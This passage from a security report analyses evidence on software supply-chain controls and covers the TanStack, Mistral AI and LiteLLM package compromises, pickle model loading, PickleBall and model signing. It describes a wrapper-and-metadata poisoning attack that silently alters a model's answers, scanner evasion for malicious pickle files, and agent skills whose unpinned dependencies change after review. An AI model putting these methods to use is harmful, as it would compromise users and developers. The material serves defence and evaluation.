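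To find out which practices mattered most, the researchers built four statistical models that predicted a package's number of vulnerabilities from its scores for individual practices. They left out practices that Scorecard often failed to measure, packages with missing scores, and four extreme packages with 36 to 217 vulnerabilities each. This left 2,268 packages, averaging 2.07 vulnerabilities each. They fitted the models to 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%.

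| Model | Variation in vulnerability counts explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 9% |
| Decision tree | 11% |
| Gradient boosting | 12% |
| Random forest | −0.8% |

The study's summary gives a range of 9% to 12%, which leaves out the random forest. A negative value means the model predicted slightly worse than guessing the average for every package. The best model left 88% of the variation unexplained.

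Zahan and colleagues found that the four most important practices were active maintenance, code review, branch protection and a published security policy. Branch protection stops people from changing the main copy of the code without, for example, a colleague's approval. A security policy usually explains how to report a flaw. The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that adopting these practices will improve security. A practice is "important" in such a model if it helps to predict the number of vulnerabilities, whether that number goes up or down. If popular projects tend to publish security policies and also attract many vulnerability reports, having a policy will be a good predictor even if it doesn't prevent any vulnerabilities.

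Pinning dependencies to exact versions also ranked highly in all four models, but the researchers dropped it from their recommendations because Scorecard measured it badly. The tool didn't read the files where npm and PyPI developers usually pin packages. It looked partly at automated GitHub workflows, and it gave the top score to projects without any. A high score could therefore mean that the developers were careful or that the tool had found nothing to inspect. Any company that includes Scorecard results in its baseline should check how the tool produced them.

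The fifth model used only the overall score. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The relationship was statistically significant but explained only 4% of the variation.

Good practices probably don't cause vulnerabilities. The researchers think the better-run packages had more of them mainly because they were popular. More people test or attack a widely used package, so a larger share of its flaws gets reported. On average, each package in the study had 427 other packages depending directly on it and 72 million downloads in a year. Earlier research had also found more vulnerabilities in projects with more developers. The study didn't control for popularity or the number of developers.

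Timing is another possible explanation. Scorecard's ratings covered only each project's previous 90 days, whereas some of the vulnerabilities were probably much older. A project might well adopt code review because many vulnerabilities had already been found in it.

Zahan and colleagues also note that the databases are incomplete. They cite another team that found 1,047 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical-records system that had only 11 CVEs at the time. Reports missing at random would mostly add noise and make any relationship harder to see. Better-run packages would look worse only if the missing reports were concentrated in badly run packages, perhaps because few people examine them, as the popularity explanation suggests.

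Another problem is that the study excludes packages with no reported vulnerabilities. Suppose 1,000 packages adopt code review, 1,000 similar ones don't, and each would have two reported vulnerabilities without it. If code review eliminates every vulnerability in half of the adopters, those 500 packages drop out of the sample. The remaining adopters have two vulnerabilities each, the same as the packages without code review, so the researchers would find no effect even though code review halved the adopters' total.

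The closest comparison that Zahan and colleagues cite is a 2022 analysis of 12,786 Java projects by the software company Sonatype. Sonatype tried to predict which projects had known vulnerabilities, and its list of important practices also included code review and branch protection. This makes it more likely that the two practices predict reported vulnerabilities but, for the same reasons as before, doesn't show that they prevent any.

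The Scorecard study is weak evidence in either direction. A company may still have good reasons to prefer suppliers that review their code, but it shouldn't expect those suppliers to have fewer reported vulnerabilities.

### The Secure by Design pledge

In 2024, CISA tried another approach and asked software companies to make public promises. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists its seven goals:

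- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password to sign in
- removing default passwords
- eliminating entire classes of vulnerability
- getting more customers to install security patches
- publishing a policy on how to report vulnerabilities
- putting more detail into vulnerability reports
- giving customers more information about intrusions

Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led Secure by Design at CISA, helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign its pledge, and have since left the agency and started a software safety organisation to take the work further (DiMolfetta, 2026).

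It is much harder to tell whether the pledge made software safer. Six months after it began, Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped to lead the work, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the pledge was already having "significant impacts" and had exceeded expectations. Signatories also told the site they had made significant improvements. These statements are not measurements, and everyone who made them had an interest in the pledge's success.

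The pledge's results are difficult to measure because CISA lets each company decide how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate progress. A company can act on all of its products, or choose a few and publish a plan for the rest. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to companies' own accounts, which cover such different things that they can't be combined into one measure. For example, Amazon Web Services wrote about extending multi-factor authentication, while Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, wrote about releasing new operating-system kernels faster.

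Many of the goals also concern activities rather than outcomes. Wider use of multi-factor authentication should reduce account takeovers, but a company that reports only the wider use hasn't shown that takeovers fell. Companies that expected to do well may also have been more likely to sign, so simply comparing signers with non-signers would probably overstate the pledge's effect.

Eliminating classes of vulnerability is the most promising goal to measure, because a company can count the flaws in a class before and after a change. Cloudflare has published a separate report on this goal, *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes*, by Pulla, Trishna and Lilly. Android has the longest and most detailed record of such a change.

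### Memory errors in Android

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, and an attacker can sometimes use one to take over the program. In C and C++, the languages used for much of Android, programmers are largely responsible for avoiding these flaws. The compiler for Rust, an alternative language, rejects most code that could contain them. Programmers can relax some of its rules, but only inside blocks they explicitly mark as unsafe.

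Around 2019, the Android team began prioritizing memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code alone. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

A share can fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the absolute numbers matter more. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google's chart shows 36 for 2024, a projection from the 27 found by September. Dividing each year's count by its share gives a rough total for that year, and so a rough number of other flaws.

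| | 2019 | 2024 (projected) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | 36 | −84% |
| Share of all flaws | 76% | 24% | |
| Other flaws (calculated) | about 70 | about 114 | about +60% |
| All flaws (calculated) | about 293 | about 150 | about −50% |

The fall in the share therefore slightly exaggerates the improvement. If the number of other flaws had stayed at 70, memory-safety flaws would have made up 34% of the total in 2024 instead of 24%. The number of memory-safety flaws still fell by more than four-fifths.

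It may seem surprising that the number could fall so far while most of the old code remained. Google's explanation is that people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most flaws are in code that is new or recently changed. If flaws disappear at a constant rate, the number per line after *t* years is

density after *t* years = original density × e^(−*t*/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google uses a lifetime of 2.5 years in its simulation. After five years, the density is then e^(−2) of the original, or about one-seventh (Google gives the reduction as a factor of 7.4). The longer lifetimes in a 2022 study of open-source projects give a factor of only 3.4. In both cases, old code becomes safer as long as programmers mostly leave it alone, and a company can get most of the benefit by changing how it writes new code.

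Google simulated a product that doubled in size every six years and took ten years to switch its new code to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, memory-safety flaws fell sharply even though the total amount of unsafe code was still growing. Android's figures followed a similar path, except for a small rise in 2023. Google published the simulation in 2024, after most of Android's decline had happened, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been.

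Some of the fall had other causes. Google was making its old C and C++ code safer at the same time, and suggests this as a possible reason the real results were better than the simulated ones. There is no version of Android without Rust to compare against, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much of the 84% came from the new language.

Vander Stoep claims that Rust reduces the density of memory-safety flaws more than 1,000-fold. He based this on about five million lines of Rust in Android, in which the team had found one potential flaw. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++, so the ratio is about 5,000. The flaw was a memory error in CrabbyAVIF, an image-handling library. The team fixed it before any public release, and another of Android's protections would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

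One flaw is very little data, but chance alone can't explain a difference this large. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6. Even 5.6 flaws in five million lines would be a rate about 900 times lower than in C and C++.

The comparison is less certain, because people have had decades to find flaws in C and C++ code but only a few years to examine Android's Rust code, and the languages may be used for different kinds of task. If people have so far found only a tenth of the memory-safety flaws in the Rust code, the ratio falls from 5,000 to 500. That would still be a very large improvement, so the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

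Another objection is that programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many memory-safety flaws per line as C and C++, they would contain about 200, but the team has found one. Unsafe Rust in Android therefore seems much safer than ordinary C++, although, again, people have had less time to examine it.

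Rust also seems to have saved work. Vander Stoep found that programmers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and that code review took about 25% less time. These savings affect the cost side of the risk table. If a control saves more through fewer failed changes than it costs, it is worth adopting even if the company has greatly overestimated how often attackers will strike.

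The old code is still dangerous. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the most serious flaw in Android's November 2026 update was a memory error in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright date. An attacker could exploit it without the user doing anything. About 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive security updates, so their owners won't get the fix.

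Monthly counts of fixed flaws vary too much to show Android's progress. The November update fixed 216, but the October update fixed only 25 (Arghire, 2026, *Android’s October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*). Annual counts, separated by vulnerability class, are much more informative.

### Why one class of flaw is easier to study

The Android figures are more convincing than the Scorecard results, mainly because they compare two kinds of flaw in the same product. Researchers who search a product harder usually find more flaws of every kind, so if memory-safety flaws had become rarer only because people had stopped looking, other flaws should have become rarer too. Instead, their number rose by about 60%. This is a much better comparison than one between two unrelated packages, which may differ in age, size, popularity and many other ways.

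The comparison is imperfect because different methods find different flaws, and researchers might have moved away from memory errors as these became harder to find. A company can guard against this by keeping its search methods the same for a few years, or by using the stored copy of the old product recommended in the previous section.

The effects of a specific change are also easier to predict in detail. If Rust is responsible, memory-safety flaws should be rare in new Rust code and persist in C++ code, but become less common as the C++ code ages. Any of these predictions could have turned out to be false. If a company instead adopts the whole SSDF and its vulnerabilities fall by 20%, the cause might be better training, faster fixes, a new scanner or a quiet year, and there is no particular part of the code where the improvement should appear. If vulnerabilities rise by 20%, the company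 can still attribute the rise to better detection.

The mechanism is also easier to verify. A compiler either accepts code or rejects it, and anyone can test which errors it catches without waiting for an attack. By contrast, assessors have to judge whether a company has "prepared its organisation", and disagreement between them makes a real effect harder to detect.

Frameworks can still be useful, including the parts whose effects are harder to measure. Responding quickly to vulnerability reports is surely worthwhile, even though it removes no class of flaw. Somebody also had to decide to use Rust, train the programmers and review the unsafe blocks, which is the kind of organisational work the SSDF covers. It is sensible to use a framework to look for gaps, and then to record the effect of each change separately, along with the class of flaw it should reduce.

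Removing a class of flaw is also a limited defence against supply-chain attacks, because an attacker can write a password-stealing program in memory-safe Rust. The Android figures therefore support security-by-design as a way to reduce vulnerabilities, but provide no evidence about malicious components.

### The missing tests on AI supply chains

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these frameworks reduces vulnerabilities or incidents in an AI supply chain. The Scorecard study covered npm and PyPI, which AI developers use, but it didn't report results for AI packages separately. The AIRS pilot tested only one model. No one has compared the control scores of Huang and colleagues with outcomes.

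Researchers now have enough vulnerabilities to attempt such a study. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers tracked more than 1,500 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, including 782 in software that coordinates AI agents and 212 in software that runs models for users. Nearly a quarter of the 212 involved either interfaces that anyone could use without signing in or a flaw that lets attackers make a server send requests for them.

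An interface that requires no sign-in is a good candidate for removal by design, because developers can require sign-in by default. Researchers could count these flaws for a year or two before and after several projects made that change. They could then compare the trend with other flaws in the same projects, and with similar projects that kept the old default. Fifty flaws across two classes and many projects is a small sample, but it would be enough to detect a very large effect like the one in Android.

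A study that measured incidents would be far harder. Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful of the 1,500 vulnerabilities. Suppose 1% of companies suffer an AI supply-chain incident each year and a framework halves this to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 companies that used the framework and another 4,700 that didn't. A single company could follow a framework for decades without learning from its own incidents whether the framework had helped. For now, tests of individual controls, such as safe model formats and version pinning, are more informative because researchers can attack these controls deliberately and repeatedly.

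## Design controls for AI packages, models and datasets

Individual controls are easier to test than whole frameworks, because a tester can give a malicious file to a loader, or an altered package to an installer, and see whether the control blocks it. Researchers have tested controls for model files this way. For packages, most of the evidence comes from real attacks, particularly the May 2026 compromise of TanStack and Mistral AI, in which some malicious releases carried genuine proof of their origin.

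### Pinning versions

Developers often request a package by a version range, such as "version 2.4 or later", and the installer picks the newest release that fits. Pinning replaces the range with one exact version. A lock file does the same for every transitive dependency and records each file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. If a downloaded file has a different hash, the installer rejects it.

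Pinning with hashes keeps out malicious new releases, as described earlier, and also catches a file that somebody has replaced without changing the version number. For example, pinned dependencies protected LiteLLM's container image during the attack on that library.

But teams eventually have to update their pins. If they do so while a malicious version is on the registry, the lock file records that version and its hash, and every later build installs it. After the May attack, Mistral (2026) therefore told customers to search their lock files, package caches, container images and private mirrors as well as their installed packages.

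### Waiting before an update

With a waiting period, the installer or update tool ignores any release younger than a set age. This blocks an attack if somebody finds and removes the malicious release before it reaches that age. The idea dates from at least 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay for a different reason. Publishers can withdraw an npm package within 72 hours, which breaks the builds of anyone who has already adopted it.

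In July 2025, GitHub added a waiting period to Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had tried the setting. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason, and the most common delay was seven days. A company should test that its own delay works, because one project misspelt the setting's name and its intended four-day delay had no effect.

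Tanaka and colleagues measured adoption, not the number of attacks prevented. The May attack suggests that even a short delay can help. An outside researcher reported the TanStack packages within about half an hour, and the registries removed Mistral's packages within four hours. A longer delay helps against better-hidden code, but seven days would have been too short for the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

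Even if everybody waited to install new releases, security companies could still detect attacks, because they scan releases automatically and don't need victims to report them. But attackers can make malware hard to trigger in a scanner. The malicious Mistral package, for example, did nothing except on Linux.

The main drawback is that the delay also holds back good updates. Attackers now exploit new vulnerabilities within about a day on average, according to the Recorded Future estimate quoted earlier, so a company that waited a week for every security fix would often be too late. It should exempt security fixes from the delay, but only when a trusted advisory lists them, because an attacker who controls a package also writes its release notes and can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix.

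### Short-lived publishing credentials

Maintainers have traditionally published packages with a token that works for months or years, and anyone who finds a copy on a laptop or in an old log can use it. Trusted publishing removes the need for this long-lived token. Maintainers tell the registry which build workflow may publish their packages. Each time that workflow runs, the build service issues a short-lived identity token, which the registry accepts as permission to publish.

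An attacker then has no lasting password to steal. But anyone who can run code inside the workflow can use the workflow's identity token until the token expires, and an old publishing token still works unless the project revokes it. The May attack illustrates both problems.

### The TanStack and Mistral AI compromise

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote a detailed account the same day, 11 May, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The attackers published the versions without stealing any npm tokens, by combining three weaknesses in the build pipeline, none of which would have been enough alone.

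The attack began with a code change proposed to TanStack, which had an automatic job that measured how such changes affected the size of its packages. The job used GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger, so it ran in the main project's security context without anyone's approval, even for changes from strangers. At 11:11 UTC the attacker added a malicious script to the proposal, and the job ran it.

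The script altered the project's build cache, a store of downloaded packages that later builds reuse. It put the altered files under the label that the release workflow would look up. Two minutes after the job saved the cache, the attacker removed the script and closed the proposal, which then appeared to change no files.

The maintainers had tried to limit the job to read-only access. But GitHub writes to the cache with a separate internal token, which that permission setting doesn't control.

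Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's code, which searched the build machine's memory for the identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. The normal publishing step never ran, because the project's tests had failed.

Installing an affected version ran a program that stole keys for cloud services, GitHub, npm and other systems. The program then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains that the installer fetched part of the malware as an optional dependency. The attacker made this part exit with an error after running, so npm discarded it and left no trace in the folder where packages normally go.

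The postmortem's summary gives a detection time of 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the first public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first release. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. It couldn't withdraw most of the packages because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them. By 21:30 the maintainers had found the cause, emptied the caches and restructured the vulnerable job. Linsley considers it lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, since a less noticeable attack could have continued for hours longer.

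The worm also reached Mistral AI, a French maker of AI models, which traced the compromise to an affected developer's device. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages became available at 22:45, less than three and a half hours after the first TanStack release. They were harmless because they tried to run a file that didn't exist.

The malicious Mistral Python package did work. Averlon's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* dates its upload to about 00:05 on 12 May and explains that it ran when a program imported it, not during installation. It then downloaded and started another program, which Mistral identified as a credential stealer.

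This release did not come through Mistral's usual pipeline, so some other way to upload packages must still have been open. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that the project normally used trusted publishing, but that its repository contained no tag, commit or workflow run for the malicious version. If a project adopts short-lived credentials but leaves older upload methods open, much of the original risk remains.

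The wider damage is harder to measure. The Russian magazine Xakep reports that security companies' counts of infected packages range from 160 to more than 400. It also reports that the attack affected two OpenAI employees' accounts, and that the attackers offered to sell what they said were about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories for $25,000. Mistral said its core repositories were unaffected. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attack affected only the company's GitHub environment, not customers' production systems.

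The table shows how four controls would probably have worked for a customer. These are deductions from the published accounts, not test results.

| Customer's control | TanStack packages | Mistral's Python package |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning with hashes | Protects, unless the customer updated during the attack | The same |
| One-day waiting period | Very probably protects | Protects |
| Turning off installation scripts | Probably protects | Fails, because the code ran on import |
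| Requiring an attestation from the project's release workflow | Fails | Protects, if the project's genuine releases carry one |

### What an attestation proves

Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, reported that the TanStack packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA (2026) later corrected this, explaining that the signatures were genuine but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and that the platform behind it did not provide the isolation level 3 requires.

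The attestations accurately named GitHub's build service, the TanStack repository and its release workflow. An attestation is evidence of where and how a build ran, but it doesn't prove that the code in the build was what the maintainers intended, that the source code was safe, or that the dependencies were clean.

Attestations can still expose impostor packages, such as the laptop-built package in the previous section or a public package that copies the name of a company's internal library. But this works only if the customer checks that the attestation names the expected repository and workflow, because an attacker can easily get a valid signature for a different repository or workflow.

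Level 3 would have helped TanStack because it requires the build platform to stop one build from poisoning a cache that another build uses, and to keep the platform's signing keys out of the build's reach. SLSA argues that such a platform would have prevented this attack. The organisation has an interest in defending its framework, and nobody has rerun the attack on a level 3 platform. But the argument is sound, because without the shared cache the attacker's code would not have reached the release workflow by this route.

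The attack could have taken another route, however. SLSA's levels don't cover the dangerous trigger that let a stranger's code run, and attackers can use the same mistake to steal other credentials. To reach level 3 on GitHub, a project also has to use a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so it has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

Another kind of check is independent rebuilding, in which someone builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. If the build normally gives identical results, a poisoned cache on the original machine would produce a visible difference. This works for many software packages but, as explained earlier, not for trained models.

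### Safe model formats and restricted loading

Loading a pickle file runs the instructions inside it. In a legitimate model file, those instructions might call a function that reads the model's weights, but an attacker can make them run a system command instead, before anyone queries the model.

The SafeTensors format removes this route because it stores only weight values and a minimal description of them, with no instructions for calling functions. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022, and it has since undergone independent security audits.

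Many publishers keep the old pickle file next to the SafeTensors file. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats received 1.7 billion downloads a month in March 2025, while those with only pickle models received more than 400 million. A company that adopts SafeTensors should therefore make its software reject pickle files, or a program may load the unsafe copy. SafeTensors also doesn't protect against custom model code or a backdoor in the weights.

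Restricted loading is an alternative for models that exist only as pickle files. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a "weights-only" loader that allows only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function not on the list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

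Flair's developers switched off PyTorch's restricted loader because the text-analysis library's models wouldn't work with it. Someone who loads a Flair model may therefore have no protection, even though PyTorch now restricts loading by default.

Scanners take the opposite approach and look for functions known to be dangerous. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes them as the most widely deployed protection for pickle models. Attackers can evade them by calling a dangerous function that isn't on the scanner's list, or by calling a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues made one model using each method, and both got past two leading scanners. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a harmless Flair model with more than a million downloads.

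A scanner and a loader may also interpret the same file differently, so that the scanner checks something other than what will run. *PickleFuzzer* searches for such discrepancies by feeding generated files to different implementations of pickle.

### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to keep the security of an allowlist while accepting more models. Its analyser reads the source code of the library that produced a model and identifies the classes and functions a normal model from that library needs. A replacement for Python's pickle loader then permits only those.

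An image-recognition library and a text library therefore get different lists. A function that one library needs to rebuild its models stays forbidden in the other, so PickleBall can accept unusual models without maintaining one long list for all libraries.

Kellas and colleagues tested it on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing.

| Measure | Result |
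|---|---|
| Malicious models blocked | 84 of 84 (100%) |
| Harmless models loaded | 79.8%, or about 201 of 252 |
| Harmless models rejected | 20.2%, or about 51 of 252 |
| Extra loading time | about 2.6% |

PyTorch's restricted loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall, so it rejected around 40% of the test set. In contrast, it couldn't fully load 15% of popular repositories. The test set therefore seems to contain an unusually large share of difficult models, and PickleBall's false-alarm rate would probably be lower for a typical collection.

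Even so, false alarms would greatly outnumber attacks. If a company loaded 1,000 models and one was malicious, PickleBall would reject about 200 harmless ones at the measured rate. Staff who have to override that many rejections may stop checking them. The company could reduce false alarms by first testing PickleBall with its usual libraries, then using it only with those where it works well.

PickleBall's perfect detection rate also needs some caution, because a tool that missed 3% of malicious models would still have an 8% chance of blocking all 84. A more serious worry is that attackers will adapt. Kellas and colleagues say that PickleBall stops malicious files from calling arbitrary functions, but an attacker might still combine permitted functions in a harmful way. That is considerably harder than naming a system command, but measuring how much harder would require a test with attackers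 who know the policy.

### Signing models

A publisher signs a model by hashing each file and signing the list of hashes with a private key. A user can then check that the files came from the holder of that key and haven't changed since they were signed. This check catches changes an attacker makes to a model on a hub or a company mirror. Like a matching checksum, a valid signature doesn't show that the model was safe when it was signed.

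A signature also covers only the files on the list. Models usually come with wrapper code, which prepares the user's question and formats the model's answer, and metadata files, which contain settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) showed how an attacker can use these files to alter a model's answers without changing its weights.

The attack works only if two files, the wrapper and the metadata, are both altered. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two codes. When the program runs, the wrapper calculates one code from the marker and another from its own text, then compares them with the stored codes. If both match, it alters the answer. Someone who inspects the metadata sees only meaningless strings. In the main experiments, the wrapper added a harmless banner to the text.

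One calculation requires a secret key at run time, which the published files don't contain, so an attacker would also have to get the key into the victim's settings. This is hard to do, and the experiments are therefore better evidence of which files the defences cover than of how often such an attack would succeed in practice.

Arif and colleagues tested four defences on five recent models, and also assessed two that verify the wrapper.

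| Defence | What it checks | Does it stop the hidden code? | Altered answers that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No | 91–100% |
| Metadata inspection | Settings files | No | 73–80% |
| Wrapper scanner | The wrapper's text | Partly | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, a prompt filter | Questions and answers | No | 68–76% |
| Partial signing | Weights and packages | No | 75–82% |
| Signing every file | Wrapper, metadata, weights and list of files | Yes, by design | Not measured |
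| TIF-BAH, a run-time check | The wrapper in use | Yes | Blocked in a controlled test |

Arif and colleagues attribute the apparent fall of 12 to 23 percentage points to differences in how programs displayed, processed or filtered the answers. The fall shouldn't be credited to partial signing, because a signature on the weights can't affect what an unsigned wrapper does, and the hidden code still activated whenever its conditions held.

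Signing every file should stop this attack because any change to the wrapper would invalidate the signature. But the user must also require the right signer, because an attacker can publish a modified copy under another name and sign all of it validly. TIF-BAH compares the wrapper with a trusted copy each time the program runs and records which version it used, but it has the same weakness because it can't detect a problem in the trusted copy.

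### Isolating data and limiting permissions

A specially made dataset file may exploit a flaw in the programs that decompress files, decode images and convert formats before training. Some datasets also come with conversion scripts. The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, covered in a later section, involved a flaw in dataset processing.

The safest way to process outside data is in a container or virtual machine that has no passwords or network access and that the company deletes afterwards. It can read the incoming files and write to one output folder. An attacker who takes control of the program that converts the files then has no passwords to steal and no direct way to send data out. A virtual machine is usually the stronger barrier, because containers on the same computer share an operating-system kernel.

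This protects the company's systems but not its model. A poisoned document contains ordinary text, so it passes through the conversion unchanged and ends up in the training data. The output also needs a simple format, because a compromised program could write a pickle file that carries the attack into the next stage.

Isolation is one application of least privilege, which means giving each program or person only the access the task requires. TanStack shows how this can go wrong. The size-measuring job had read-only permission but could still write to the cache. The release workflow needed permission to publish, but code running during its tests could use that permission too. A safer design would run the tests in a separate job with no publishing rights and build the release without restoring a cache that untrusted jobs can change.

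A company can test whether the limits work by running a harmless program in each job that tries to read a fake password, contact an outside server and write to shared storage. If any attempt succeeds, the job has more access than it should. A test that included the cache would have revealed TanStack's problem, but a review of the permission settings alone would not have.

### Reviewing agent skills after each change

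An agent skill should have access only to the files and credentials it needs. A skill that summarises documents, for example, should be able to read one folder but not see the user's passwords. Review before installation can catch a skill that is already malicious, but a later update can add something harmful. A company should therefore keep its own copy of the version it reviewed and block any update until somebody has examined the changes.

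Even this isn't enough if the skill downloads other code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in January 2026, in which a script listed a required package without pinning its version. At the time of the review, the package was harmless or didn't yet exist. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it the next time it ran.

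No file in the skill had changed, so a rule requiring a new review after each edit would not have triggered one. A better scanner wouldn't have helped during the original review either, because there was no malicious code to find then. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* concludes that pinning and lock files would block this attack with almost no extra work for the skill's author.

The reviewer should therefore treat a skill and all its dependencies as one bundle, record a hash for every file, and require another review when any hash changes. Instructions that tell the agent to read a web page create a similar problem, because the page's owner can change the text after the review. To prevent this, the company can store an approved copy of the page. If the skill needs live information, limits on what the agent can do after reading the page matter more than the review.

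### Comparing the controls

A dash marks a control for which the evidence above consists of incidents or reasoning, without a measured effect.

| Control | Attack it stops | Best measured effect | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning with hashes | Automatic installation of a malicious release, or a swapped file | — | An update during the attack pins the malicious version |
| Waiting period | Malicious releases that somebody finds quickly | — | Well-hidden backdoors, and late security fixes |
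| Short-lived publishing credentials | Use of a stolen long-lasting token | — | Code inside the workflow, or old tokens that still work |
| Provenance attestation | Packages from the wrong source or build service | — | A compromised build in the right place |
| SafeTensors | Code that runs when weights load | — (the format has no instructions to run) | Custom model code, backdoored weights and leftover pickle files |
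| PyTorch's restricted loader | Pickle files that call unapproved functions | Compatibility only: 15.4% of sampled repositories had a model it couldn't load | Libraries that switch it off |
| PickleBall | Pickle files that call functions the library doesn't need | Blocked 84 of 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of harmless ones | Harmful combinations of permitted functions |
| Signing only weights and packages | Changes to those files | No protection against an altered wrapper: 75–82% of altered answers remained | Unsigned wrappers and settings |
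| Signing every file | Any change after signing | — | A malicious publisher, or a user who accepts the wrong signer |
| Isolated data processing | Theft through a flaw in data-reading software | — | Poisoned training examples |
| Least privilege | Use of one compromised job to reach other systems | — | Access that the permission settings don't show |
| Review of skills after each change | Malicious updates to a skill | — | Unpinned packages and web pages that change separately |

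## Continuous monitoring and how quickly attacks are found

When an attack gets past a company's design controls, somebody has to notice and stop it. In several 2026 attacks on AI packages, security companies spotted the malicious release within minutes, but the package often stayed available for an hour or more, and the stolen keys kept working for much longer. Monitoring reduces harm only if the whole response, from detecting the attack to cancelling the last stolen key, is faster than the attacker.

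### From signal to containment

A company can monitor five parts of its AI supply chain, though it usually relies on registries and security firms for the first.

| What to watch | Example of a signal | Possible containment |
|---|---|---|
| Package registries | A new release contains code that runs whenever Python starts | The registry quarantines the release |
| The company's dependencies | A build includes a version that appears on a malware list | Block the version and rebuild the product |
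| Model files | A file's hash differs from the approved one | Refuse to load it and restore the approved copy |
| Build jobs | A job contacts an unfamiliar address | Stop the job and cancel every key it could read |
| Running systems | The assistant's server starts an unknown program | Isolate the server and cancel its keys |

A signal does nothing until monitoring software turns it into an alert, somebody (or an automatic rule) decides what to do, and the containment takes effect. The delays add up:

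time to containment = time to signal + time to alert + time to decide + time to act

Removing a malicious package from a registry protects only people who haven't installed it yet. The malware may have copied everyone else's keys within minutes, and they need to revoke those keys before the attacker uses them. A company can therefore lose data even when the registry removes the package quickly, and can sometimes avoid harm when the removal is slow.

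### The March attack on LiteLLM

The first LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that many projects run in their build pipelines. According to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project by exploiting `pull_request_target`, the GitHub trigger that later let attackers into TanStack. About three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. Pipelines that requested one of those versions by its tag then ran the attackers' code.

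LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). The scanner could read LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token, and malicious code in the scanner copied it. LiteLLM acknowledged in its *security townhall updates* that the compromised component had access to secrets it shouldn't have had. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52.

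LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, which Python processes every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program used LiteLLM. Both versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets.

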